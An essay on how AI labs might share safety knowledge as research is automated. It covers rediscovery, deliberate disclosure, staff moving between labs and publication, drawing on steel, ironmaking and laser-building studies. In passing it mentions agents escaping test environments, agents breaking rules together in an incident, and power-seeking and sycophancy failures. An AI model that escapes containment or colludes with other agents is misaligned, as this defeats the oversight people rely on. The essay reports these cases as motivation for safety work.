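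The lag also leaves out the time a lab spends using a model before releasing it. If that period were six months, as it was with GPT-4, and the lag were four months, outsiders would get an equivalent open model ten months after the lab's staff got the original. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every four months, the lab's newest models would by then handle tasks more than five times as long.

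### Finding the same result again

A lab can also discover a rival's result independently. This may become more common because agents working on the same problem tend to try the same things. When Wen and colleagues did not assign their nine agents research directions, the agents quickly converged on a few approaches. In the follow-up, 95% of the methods against power seeking used the same family of training techniques. Agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction, so a lab might lose little by not hearing outside ideas.

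Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score in behavioural tests to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Another lab with a similar agent might get much of the benefit of Anthropic's methods without knowing what they are.

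However, the agents within each project were copies of the same model and could read one another's findings, so agents at different labs may converge less. Agents are also more likely to find obvious methods than unusual ones. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the best one against power seeking did much better in behavioural tests than the usual approach, but the best one against sycophancy did worse than the usual approach. A rival whose agents used only familiar techniques could miss the better method against power seeking.

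Adding rediscovery to the invented example of staff who change jobs makes a large difference. In that example, automation cut the number of people who could take a particular result to a rival from 1.6 to 0.16 a year. Suppose that the rival would also discover the result independently at a rate of 0.5 times a year before automation and 2 times a year afterwards:

before: 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1 opportunities a year

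after: 0.16 + 2 = 2.16 opportunities a year

If moves and discoveries happen independently, the rival has about an 88% chance of learning the result within a year in both cases. But this depends heavily on how much faster rediscovery becomes.

| Independent discoveries a year after automation | Total opportunities a year | Chance of learning the result within a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
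| 0.5 (no change) | 0.66 | 48% | 18 months |
| 1 (twice as many) | 1.16 | 69% | 10 months |
| 2 (four times as many) | 2.16 | 88% | 5.6 months |
| 4 (eight times as many) | 4.16 | 98% | 2.9 months |

In this example, rediscovery has to become almost four times as frequent to make up for the lost movers. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled. If rediscovery also only doubled in frequency, the average wait would rise from just under six months to about ten.

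Rediscovery also wastes time and computing power that the second lab could have used for something new. Chan, Winter and colleagues mention duplicated effort as one reason adding more researchers brings diminishing returns.

The bigger problem is that a lab may have to suffer an incident to rediscover its lesson. A lab can find a training method through harmless experiments, but it may not learn that its agents can escape from a test environment until they do. The rival in the example might still learn the lesson in about six months, but through the same accident. If five labs each learned it this way, there would be five incidents instead of one.

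Automated research doesn't solve this problem, because agents need a score they can improve. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother testing. Wen and colleagues similarly expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

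A lab that deliberately tries to make its models misbehave may find some unknown failures before they cause damage, but it would know where to look if another lab had told it what went wrong. Once researchers have a good test for a failure, agents can start looking for a fix right away. In the follow-up project, agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the experienced researchers' best idea, though the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The most useful thing to share about an incident may therefore be a description of the failure and a test for it, which would be much shorter than a full log and would probably reveal less about how the lab trains its models.

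## The case that the outcome will depend on what companies choose to share

Another lab gets a description of a failure, or a test for it, only if the company that wrote it decides to share it. A company has much less control over what employees take with them when they resign, since no contract can remove what they have learned. According to the third view, companies' decisions about what to share will matter more as research is automated. If departing staff carry less safety knowledge, what other labs learn will depend more on those decisions.

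In the earlier invented example, staff who change jobs give a rival 1.6 opportunities a year to learn a safety result before automation and 0.16 afterwards. Suppose the company's publications and private exchanges add another 0.4 in both cases, ignoring rediscovery. Doubling these disclosures would raise the total by 20% before automation (from 2 to 2.4) and by 71% afterwards (from 0.56 to 0.96). Stopping them would reduce the total by the same percentages.

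The forecast therefore depends on when companies are willing to help their competitors. Economists have found several industries in which they often do.

### Engineers who traded with rivals

In *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), von Hippel describes interviews with managers at 11 American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. Ten of the firms routinely traded proprietary know-how with other companies, sometimes direct rivals. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent their own staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. The exception, Quanex, said it had nothing to learn from the others. Von Hippel had included it only because other firms told him it behaved differently. He could not check what managers said about their trading, but they independently gave very similar accounts.

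An engineer with a problem typically called someone they had met at a conference. That person considered whether the answer was vital to their own firm and whether the caller might be useful later. If they helped, the caller owed them a favour. Nobody kept an exact count of favours, but firms expected a fair return. As Bayou Steel put it, "How much is exchanged depends on what the other guy knows".

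Von Hippel explained this with a simple model. Let R be the profit a firm makes from a piece of know-how that its rival also has, and ΔR the extra profit from keeping it exclusive. Two firms each start with one piece that the other lacks. If both share, each earns 2R, and if neither does, each earns R + ΔR. Both earn more by trading when R is greater than ΔR. The table shows one firm's profit, in millions of dollars, if R were $5 million.

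| What happens | ΔR = $2 million | ΔR = $8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 10 | 10 |
| Neither shares | 7 | 13 |
| The firm takes its rival's know-how and gives nothing | 12 | 18 |
| The firm shares and gets nothing | 5 | 5 |

A firm always earns most by taking and giving nothing, so trading lasts only if both sides expect to need each other again.

The value of keeping know-how exclusive can also change quickly. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they freely exchanged most know-how, but stopped when an important government contract was coming up and resumed once someone had won it. Rivals could have worked out the same things themselves, but not before the deadline. AI labs that are always trying to beat a competitor's next model may always have this reason to withhold what they know.

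Most of the know-how was minor, such as how to stop a machine jamming by controlling the moisture in wood. Von Hippel thought informal trading worked best when know-how was protected only by secrecy and was worth too little to justify negotiating an agreement. An engineer could pass it on without asking anyone. Automation could make this harder, because an engineer who only supervises agents may not know the answer when a colleague at another company calls. The company could still find the answer in the agents' logs and send it, but staff might not bother to get approval for such a small favour.

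Companies did not always control these trades. One minimill was the only company that could roll a particular steel shape, which earned it an extra $140 a ton until its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting. This infuriated the sales department. A lab that replaces informal conversations with formal exchanges would have fewer such leaks, but its rivals might learn less.

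### Ironmakers who published their designs

Private trading leaves out firms that have nothing to offer. Allen's *Collective invention* (1983) described a more open arrangement among ironmakers in England's Cleveland district between 1850 and 1875. These firms spent little on research but freely told competitors how they had built their blast furnaces and how well the furnaces worked, according to Nuvolari's *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001). Over time, firms built taller furnaces and used hotter air, which reduced the fuel they needed.

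Allen found this openness puzzling, because the firms were speeding up progress that would lower the price of iron and hurt them. He suggested that they might have valued the publicity more than the lost profit, been unable to keep their designs secret, or benefited from openness under special conditions. Von Hippel suspected that they were really trading know-how, and that they published the valuable parts only after these were no longer worth keeping secret. AI labs could do the same, and outsiders could not tell from how much the labs publish.

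An industry can also change how much it shares. Boulton & Watt, whose steam engines pumped water out of Cornish mines, held a patent until 1800 and refused to license it, which frustrated local engineers who wanted to improve the design. In the early nineteenth century, Cornwall gradually became another place where rivals shared technical information, and Nuvolari credits this sharing with a steady stream of improvements.

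### Why safety differs from an ordinary trade secret

A serious accident at one AI company could reduce trust in all of them and lead governments to restrict the whole industry, so companies have a reason to share safety knowledge even if they get nothing back. Von Hippel gives an example from the chemical industry, where rivals shared proprietary information about the hazards of dioxin. This reason doesn't usually apply to knowledge that only improves efficiency, since a steelmaker, for example, doesn't usually suffer when a rival's furnace wastes fuel.

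Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, then all at OpenAI, analysed the incentives more generally. Each company may want to spend less on safety so that it can move faster, even though all of them would prefer a world in which everyone was careful. In their model, a company cooperates if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here p is the probability the company assigns to its rival cooperating. The company's payoff is a if both cooperate, b if only it does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. Cooperation becomes more attractive as companies trust each other more, which raises p, or as they expect to suffer more if nobody is careful, which lowers d. The paper calls the second factor "shared downside".

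Askell and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean investing enough in safety, which a company could do without telling anyone its methods. But they also recommend joint safety research, because companies that have solutions to safety problems lose less by being careful and gain less by cutting corners. They warn that research results and code can be hard to separate from a company's product plans and technical infrastructure.

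In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and did not need an exemption from competition law to do so, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three also plan to set up a standards body without government oversight. But agreeing on standards is easier than giving a rival a profitable method, and neither article mentions a company doing the latter.

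### What a company gains by sharing

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sharing a safety method would cut a rival's yearly risk of a serious accident from 4% to 3%. Such an accident would cost the company that shares the method $20 billion in lost trust and new restrictions. Its expected gain from sharing is

(0.04 − 0.03) × $20 billion = $200 million a year

Sharing is profitable only if the competitive advantage the company gives up is worth less than that. A company that considers only its own profits should share the method if doing so would lose it $150 million a year, but not if it would lose $300 million.

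The public might prefer that the company share the method. If the accident would also do $100 billion of damage to everyone else, sharing would save them an expected $1 billion a year. The company that stood to lose $300 million by sharing would still keep the method secret, even though some of that money would probably go to its rival, making the world's total loss smaller than the company's.

The $20 billion figure also depends on people blaming the whole industry. If customers switched from the rival to the other company after the accident and brought it $5 billion in new business, that company's net loss would be $15 billion and its expected gain from sharing would fall to $150 million. If people blamed only the rival, the other company might even profit from the accident, and would then lack this financial reason to prevent it.

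### How automation could change the decision

Automation could make sharing more valuable, because more capable models could cause worse accidents and a rival's agents might apply a shared method more thoroughly than its staff could. But the rival could also respond to the extra safety by taking more risks, which is known as risk compensation. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a model of the trade-off between safety and performance, predicts less risk compensation when companies are already close to the limit of what their systems can do.

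| Situation | Fall in the rival's yearly risk | Cost of an accident to the sharer | Expected yearly gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 percentage point | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Accidents become worse | 1 point | $60 billion | $600 million |
| The rival applies the method more thoroughly | 2 points | $20 billion | $400 million |
| The rival takes more risks in response | 0.5 points | $20 billion | $100 million |

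The advantage a company gives up by sharing could also grow. When a lab uses each model to help build the next, a small lead may become a large one. If keeping the method secret were worth $700 million a year instead of $150 million, sharing would not pay in any of these cases.

Faster rediscovery makes a secret worth less, but it also reduces the harm that sharing prevents, so it does not necessarily favour sharing. The company that gains $200 million a year from sharing and gives up $150 million comes out $50 million ahead. If its rival would discover the method in three months anyway, both figures fall to a quarter, to $50 million and $37.5 million, and sharing leaves the company only $12.5 million ahead.

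Whether sharing is worthwhile could then depend on its cost. If it cost $20 million to write up the method, have lawyers review it and help the rival use it, sharing would be worthwhile over a year but not over three months. If agents cut that cost to $5 million, sharing would be worthwhile over either period. Labs that want to keep sharing short-lived lessons may therefore need a quick, cheap way to approve sharing them.

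### When a safety method also makes models more useful

Some safety methods also improve a company's products. For example, a technique that gets a strong model to follow its supervisors' intentions may make it better at the work customers pay for. A company that shares such a technique gives up more of its advantage than if it shared a method that only improves safety, and it could help a rival build dangerous capabilities sooner.

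A company can reduce this problem by sharing only a warning and a test, or it can ask for something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact between competitors in which the one behind agrees not to pursue a certain kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. They focus mainly on competition between great powers. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the competitors is neither too small nor too large.

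Helping a rival catch up could make the rival more careful or less. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development, so a lab that catches up might take fewer risks. But the experiment tested individuals in a simplified game, so it is weak evidence about how companies would behave. Askell and colleagues, by contrast, expect close competition to make cooperation harder, because cutting corners is more tempting when it could decide who leads.

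### When others take without giving

A company may use what other labs publish and keep its own methods secret. It might also do less safety research because it expects others to do it. Labs that exchange knowledge privately can stop dealing with such a company, as minimill engineers could, but a lab that publishes its work cannot keep anyone from using it.

The threat of punishment deters cheating only if the labs expect to keep trading. Suppose two labs have the payoffs in von Hippel's model, and each would stop sharing for good if the other cheated once. Honest trading is worthwhile only if the chance of another round after each trade is at least ΔR/R. With R at $5 million and ΔR at $2 million, the minimum chance is 40%. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game that companies play only once. A lab that expects its next breakthrough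 to put it permanently ahead has little reason to trade honestly to keep the other lab sharing.

Free-riding matters less when the main aim is to prevent accidents. In the example above, the company gains $200 million a year because the rival becomes safer, whether or not the rival shares anything in return. The company may still regret paying for all the research, but it would be worse off if it kept the method secret.

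### When a safety reputation depends on secrecy

If customers pay more for the safest model, a company that shares its safety methods helps its rivals compete for those customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, which he leads, has tried to create a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. This competition encourages companies to develop better methods, but also to keep the best ones to themselves.

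But customers find it hard to judge a method they cannot see. A company that publishes its work lets outsiders test its claims and gets credit for the idea, much as Cleveland's ironmakers may have enjoyed publicising their furnaces. It can still stay ahead by applying the method better than its rivals.

Anthropic's strategy also depends on other companies adopting its safety practices. Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that they have less incentive to adopt them as Anthropic becomes a stronger competitor for revenue and contracts. He acknowledges that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks share features with Anthropic's, though the companies may have developed them in parallel. Even if a lab will share a method, its rivals may not want to be seen copying it.

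## How much knowledge moves with staff

A researcher who changes jobs can take safety knowledge to a rival even if neither company has decided to share it. The argument that automation will reduce the spread of safety knowledge depends on this route mattering a great deal. If labs learned about safety mostly from papers, they could lose most of the researchers who move between them and still learn nearly as much.

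Nobody has measured how much safety knowledge moves with staff. But for about 50 years sociologists and economists have studied how other technical knowledge moves, and newer datasets record AI workers' job changes.

### Building a laser from papers

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique reached seven British laboratories. He found them by asking each laboratory who else was building the laser, then interviewed staff at these laboratories and at the five in North America that helped bring the technique to Britain. It was easy to tell when a laboratory had acquired the knowledge, because its laser would work.

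Collins spoke to nobody who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with access to internal reports, though several had tried. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article contains enough to prove you have done the work but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

The papers left out some very simple knowledge. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes a large, heavy capacitor that had to sit close to the laser's top electrode. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold it there, but someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, making the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work.

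All seven laboratories learned through personal contact, but usually without hiring anyone. Of the 12 main transfers that Collins mapped, only four involved a person moving for a long period. The others relied on visits and telephone calls. His study is therefore good evidence that people carry knowledge that papers leave out, but weaker evidence that they have to change jobs to pass it on.

Hiring someone from another laboratory does have one advantage over visiting it. The British universities saw each other as competitors, and some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they thought to ask about. Someone who has joined the laboratory wants its laser to work, and so has reason to mention the capacitor without being asked.

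The laser also casts doubt on the premise that knowledge will stop moving if people understand their work less well. The laboratories that passed on the technique did not fully understand it, and one builder had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked, but visitors could still copy what they saw. Another AI lab might likewise be able to copy a safety technique that nobody can explain, provided it gets the code and a working example.

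Copying without understanding was unreliable, though. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up. In another case, a laboratory supplied equations for the electrode shapes and implied that they had to be very precise. One group found the shapes impossible to machine. A second British laboratory filed them roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

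Relying on a few experts also takes time away from their own work. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that requests for lectures and conference appearances had halted his development programme for a full year. If automation left only two people at a lab who could explain a safety result, they might be too busy to help every other lab that asked.

### Following inventors through their patents

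Interviews like these take a long time, so economists have often used patents instead. A patent lists its inventors and usually their employer, and it cites earlier patents. Researchers can therefore see when an inventor starts patenting for a new company and whether that company begins to cite the inventor's old work.

*Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) applied this method to important semiconductor inventions. It found that knowledge tended to stay local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and that this was more common where engineers often moved between nearby firms. This fits the idea that engineers carry knowledge with them, but regions with frequent job moves may also have more conferences, shared suppliers and friendships between employees of different companies, which could have the same effect.

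*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. Hiring was more likely to transfer knowledge when the new employer was less tied to its own earlier technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the employer already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the employer's core business. If the same applies to AI, a safety researcher might bring more new knowledge to a company with little safety research than to another frontier lab that already works on the same problems, though the frontier lab could be better at using what the researcher knows.

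These studies share the problem that companies may hire people whose ideas they already use. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) found that firms cited their future recruits' patents more than similar patents even before the recruits joined. It therefore measured how much citations to a recruit's old patents rose after the move, compared with the change for similar patents whose inventors had not moved.

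After adjusting for this, they estimated that hiring an inventor increased the firm's use of the inventor's earlier ideas by about 202%. The increase was from a low base, as the firm went from citing one in 71 of the recruit's patents each year to about one in 25. Recruits building on their own earlier work accounted for almost half of the increase, and their share stayed high for years. Inventors who had not collaborated with the recruit accounted for only about a third.

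A company that hires an expert gets the expert's skills right away, but its other staff may learn little from the expert. If the expert leaves, much of the knowledge probably leaves too. AI agents could change this. A recruit who supervises many agents could write their own methods into the agents' instructions and spread them through the new lab within days, at least for the methods they can put into words.

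Knowledge can also travel back to the company an employee left. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, a study of semiconductor firms, found that companies that lost staff were more likely afterwards to cite patents from the firms that hired those staff. A likely reason is that former colleagues keep in touch.

### Michigan's accidental experiment

Researchers can also study job changes through non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a rival for a set time. Simply comparing places that enforce them with places that don't reveals little, because a region like Silicon Valley differs from others in many ways. Michigan accidentally changed its law on these agreements, which provided a better test.

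A 1905 Michigan statute made non-compete agreements void. The state repealed it in March 1985 as part of a general reform of competition law, apparently without considering the effect on non-competes. One lawyer who worked there at the time recalled that "we were not even thinking about noncompete language". *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) compared Michigan inventors with inventors in ten other states that did not enforce the agreements, including California. It used patents to follow 98,468 people active before the repeal and detected 27,478 moves between employers in the same state.

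Excluding the car industry, which had its own upheavals, the rate at which Michigan inventors changed employers fell by 19.8% relative to the other states. Michigan's rate did not fall outright, but it did not keep up as inventors elsewhere moved increasingly often. The rate was a further 12.4% lower for inventors whose technical skills were one standard deviation more specialised than average. The published version, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), reports the same pattern.

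An expert in a narrow field has few possible employers outside the companies a non-compete agreement covers. Many AI safety researchers are probably in this position, because skill in testing frontier models is most valuable to other companies that have them.

A 19.8% fall is still small compared with the fall automation might cause. In the earlier invented example, a 19.8% fall would reduce the number of people who take a particular result to a rival from 1.6 to about 1.3 a year, whereas automation reduced it to 0.16. The Michigan study also measured only whether people moved, not what they taught their new colleagues.

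### What patents miss about safety

Patents are an imperfect record even of ordinary inventions. Many inventors and whole industries do not patent, and researchers who use patents to track inventors between employers can miss a job if the inventor filed nothing while there. Patent examiners add many of the citations in patents, and companies add others to avoid lawsuits.

The gaps in patent and citation records are much larger for safety knowledge. Suppose a tester joins a new lab and shows it how to bring out a dangerous ability that its own tests had missed. The lab would gain valuable evaluation know-how, but there would be no invention to patent and no citation. The same is true of a warning about a failure at the tester's old lab.

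The patent studies show that hiring can move technical ideas between rival companies, but we can't use them to estimate what share of safety knowledge moves this way. A company has to write down a safety technique to patent it, so patent citations are least useful for tracking tacit knowledge.

### What AI workers bring to a new employer

Two recent studies follow AI workers through job records instead of patents. Both use data from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles employment histories.

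Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, searched about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI-related words and identified 1.2 million AI workers. They then asked whether listed companies sold more, given their staff, capital and materials, when they hired AI workers from companies that employed a lot of them. For each hiring company they calculated

AI pool = sum over source firms of (AI workers as a share of the source's staff × share of the AI recruits who came from it)

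If a company hired three AI workers from a firm where 10% of staff did AI work and one from a firm where 2% did, its AI pool would be 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%.

A larger AI pool went with slightly higher sales. The estimate was around 0.5%, which in this kind of model means that doubling the pool goes with about 0.35% more sales. Earlier studies found an equivalent figure of 2% to 3% for hiring ordinary IT workers, but AI workers made up only about 0.2% of the workforce, compared with 2% for IT workers. Dividing each estimate by the workforce share gives 2.5 for AI and 1 to 1.5 for IT, so AI hiring had roughly twice the effect relative to its share of the workforce. Wang and colleagues put the difference at two to three times.

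They also found that the benefit came mainly from hiring people who had worked at "flat" companies, which have few layers of management, or at companies that ran many experiments. AI workers from these companies tended to have had broader jobs, and they got larger pay rises when they moved. Automation might produce more such generalists, though each might know less about any one project.

The finding about flat companies is weaker than it looks because the study's measure of flatness may partly reflect company size. The study divided a company's number of employees by its number of management levels, so a company with 1,200 staff and six levels scores 200, while one with 120 staff and three levels scores 40.

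*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) uses about 535 million records to map job moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The 10% of companies that hired the most AI workers received 55.8% of all moves by AI workers in 2010 and 73% in 2022. If knowledge travels with these workers, a growing share of it is going to a small group of companies.

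The leading group of companies also changed more in AI than in other kinds of work. The researchers ranked companies by how many workers they attracted, giving more weight to workers from other well-connected companies. About 73% of American companies in the top tenth of the AI ranking were still there a year later, compared with about 91% in the ranking for other workers. A lab outside the leading group therefore had some chance of joining it and gaining access to more experienced staff.

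A rise of one standard deviation in the AI ranking was associated with a market value about 2.3% higher the following year, after controlling for the company's size and number of AI staff. Better access to knowledge could explain this, but so could good business prospects that attracted both workers and investors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that financial results do not directly measure knowledge transfer.

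Both studies provide little evidence about frontier labs, because they measure outcomes only at listed companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the years covered. Their data also end before AI agents did much research. Gains in sales or market value also don't show that safety knowledge moved, because a company can achieve them by hiring AI workers who teach it nothing about safety.

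### Where frontier lab staff go

Zeki Data, a British data company, has counted staff moves at the frontier labs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at 10 companies, based on public information that Zeki compiled in August 2026.

| Company | People hired for each one who left | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 |
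|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 12 (second quarter of 2023), about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not reported |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |

A high ratio of hires to departures can mean that few people leave or that the company is hiring very quickly. The growth figures help separate the two. If Anthropic hires 22 people for each one who leaves, it gains 21 for each departure. Growth of 152% in a year would then imply departures equal to about 7% of the staff it had at the start of the year (1.52 ÷ 21). The same calculation gives about 21% for OpenAI. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025 alone, but they suggest that Anthropic loses a smaller share of its staff.

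In the 12 months before the analysis, 60% of the people who left DeepMind went to direct rivals: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Others started companies, which may spread knowledge more widely but brings less of it to the labs now training the most capable models.

People move between labs much more in some directions than in others. According to figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire, reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025), engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1.

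If people are the main carriers of safety knowledge, Anthropic has learned much more from its rivals than they have learned from it. The lessons its staff have drawn from running hundreds of AI agents on safety problems would reach OpenAI or DeepMind slowly through staff moves, even before automation reduced the number of people who understood them. Informal contact could offset some of this, as it seems to have done among the semiconductor firms, because many people at Anthropic have former colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind.

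Zeki's data do not separate safety researchers from anyone else. They also leave out managers and executives, who may know more than most researchers about what went wrong in an incident and why the company responded as it did. The analysis relies on public information, so it may undercount staff.

### Did techniques follow the people who moved?

The best-known move by people concerned with safety came in 2021, when a group of OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic, reportedly because they worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, also moved to Anthropic in 2024, and complained as he left that OpenAI was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

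Each move has a plausible link to a specific technique. Dario Amodei, one of those founders, and Leike co-wrote a 2017 paper on training AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour. Anthropic later used human feedback to train Claude. Leike also co-wrote the December 2023 paper in which OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong supervision, the problem that Anthropic gave its agents in April 2026.

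These people may well have influenced what Anthropic chose to work on. But OpenAI had published both techniques, so Anthropic could have learned the basics without hiring anyone. The 2017 paper was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, where Leike then worked, so the two labs had shared the idea before any of these moves.

The authors may also have brought knowledge that the papers left out, such as which versions had failed or how to tell a real improvement from a lucky score. Collins found this kind of contribution in the laser laboratories. There appears to be no public evidence that it happened in either case, but staff bound by confidentiality agreements would have had good reason not to describe it.

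A more recent move has even less publicly known connection to safety. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* cites a report that Lilian Weng was returning to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab, a startup she co-founded, to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. She could bring back useful experience, but the report identifies no technique that she took from either company to the other.

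There is good evidence that the people moved and that their new employers worked on related techniques, but it is still an inference that the moves caused that work or made it better. The case would be stronger if a practice that one lab had never published appeared at a second lab soon after someone who knew it arrived, but not at similar labs that had hired nobody with that experience.

Groups of people who move together may transfer more knowledge than individuals do, because colleagues can recreate shared habits that none of them could fully explain alone. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. If members of a safety team moved together, their new employer might learn much more than it would from a single recruit, and their old employer might lose the ability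 to do the work.

### What the law lets people take with them

With some exceptions, California law voids any contract under which a person is "restrained from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". The state's courts have also stopped companies from avoiding the rule by writing another state's law into the contract. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so their researchers can generally leave one and start work at the other immediately.

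Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where courts can enforce reasonable non-compete terms. In June 2025 Nolan reported that the company was said to be holding some AI researchers to terms of six to 12 months while paying their normal salaries. If task lengths grow at the pace Anthropic estimates, a researcher who sat out such a term would return to models that could handle tasks about three to eight times as long, and much of their advice on testing particular models would be out of date.

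California researchers still have to keep their former employers' secrets. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) note that every American state bars departing employees from revealing trade secrets, whether or not it allows non-compete agreements. A secrecy rule is harder to enforce than a non-compete agreement, because the old employer seldom knows what a former employee tells the new one. This is one reason companies like non-compete agreements, which stop the employee from joining a competitor in the first place.

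A researcher can usually take general skills to a new job, such as knowing how to write a good test for deception, but not confidential code, data or results. The fact that a former employer's unreleased model failed such a test is probably confidential. Safety knowledge often falls between the two. The hardest cases are lessons that combine skills with confidential results, such as that a certain monitoring method stops working once models reach a certain level of ability. A careful researcher may not share such a lesson, even if the old employer would have been happy for its rival to know.

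Lawsuits could make people even more careful. Apple is suing OpenAI, where Axios says more than 400 former Apple employees now work. Apple alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates. The allegation doesn't concern AI safety, but a lab that fears a similar case may tell its interviewers and new staff not to discuss a previous employer's work at all. Labs could help safety lessons spread despite this caution by giving departing employees a written list of the ones they are free to share.

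### A closing window

Axios reports that some researchers worry they will lose bargaining power, and with it their high pay, as AI systems take over more of the work of improving models. This gives them a reason to accept a rival's offer now, so automation might increase movement between labs for a while before reducing it. If so, high turnover in 2026 would be a poor guide to turnover once labs need fewer researchers.

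Companies will also pay a lot to keep certain people. OpenAI reportedly offered some employees retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus at least $20 million in extra equity, to keep them from joining Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's startup. A lab could make similar offers to the few people who understood its best safety methods. But those are the people a rival would most want to hire, and some researchers care more about computing power, influence or a company's mission than about money.

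### Measuring the movement of safety knowledge

No public dataset appears to track safety staff separately, or the safety knowledge they carry. Researchers could build a rough one from published papers by listing who wrote each lab's safety papers, recording when those people changed employers, and checking whether the new employer began using their methods sooner than labs that had not hired them. They would also need to compare these methods with similar ones whose authors did not move, as Singh and Agrawal did with patents, because a lab may hire people whose methods it was about to adopt anyway.

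Such a dataset would miss anything the labs don't publish, including most lessons from incidents and much of their evaluation know-how. To study those, someone would have to interview staff, as Collins did with the laser builders. They could choose a few tests that several labs now run successfully and ask the staff at each lab how they learned to run them, whom they called when they got stuck, and whether they could have managed with the paper alone. The labs would have to allow the interviews, which would be most useful if they began soon, while people still do enough of the work to remember it.

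## Publication: what labs release, what they withhold, and proposed norms

Every other lab can read a paper the day it comes out, even if no researchers change jobs. If automation leaves fewer people able to carry safety knowledge to a rival lab, publication could make up part of the loss. But labs would have to keep publishing their safety work, in enough detail for rivals to use it.

### How much safety research labs publish

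*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 technical papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, fewer than three a month across the three companies. The researchers read through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with safety-related terms in the title and a first author from one of the three.

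Thirty-one of the papers dealt with training models on human feedback and 19 with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another 10 dealt with making models behave reliably on unusual inputs, and nine with testing models for dangerous abilities. None was mainly about the safety of AI systems that interact with each other, or about limiting the damage a misaligned model could do. These papers would have done little to prepare a lab for agents that break rules together, as in the Hugging Face incident.

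Delaney and colleagues counted only papers, so they missed unpublished research and anything a company shared in another form. They point out that a company may hold safety research back because it would help competitors or foreign governments, or because nobody wants to write it up. The first version of the study also left out some relevant papers because of a bug in the code, an error they corrected in September 2024.

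*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. A keyword search, followed by a check with an OpenAI model, identified 1,178 papers about safety and reliability, of which 383 had authors at the companies. The company total is almost five times the earlier one, but this study covers more companies and a longer period, and it includes topics such as privacy and bias.

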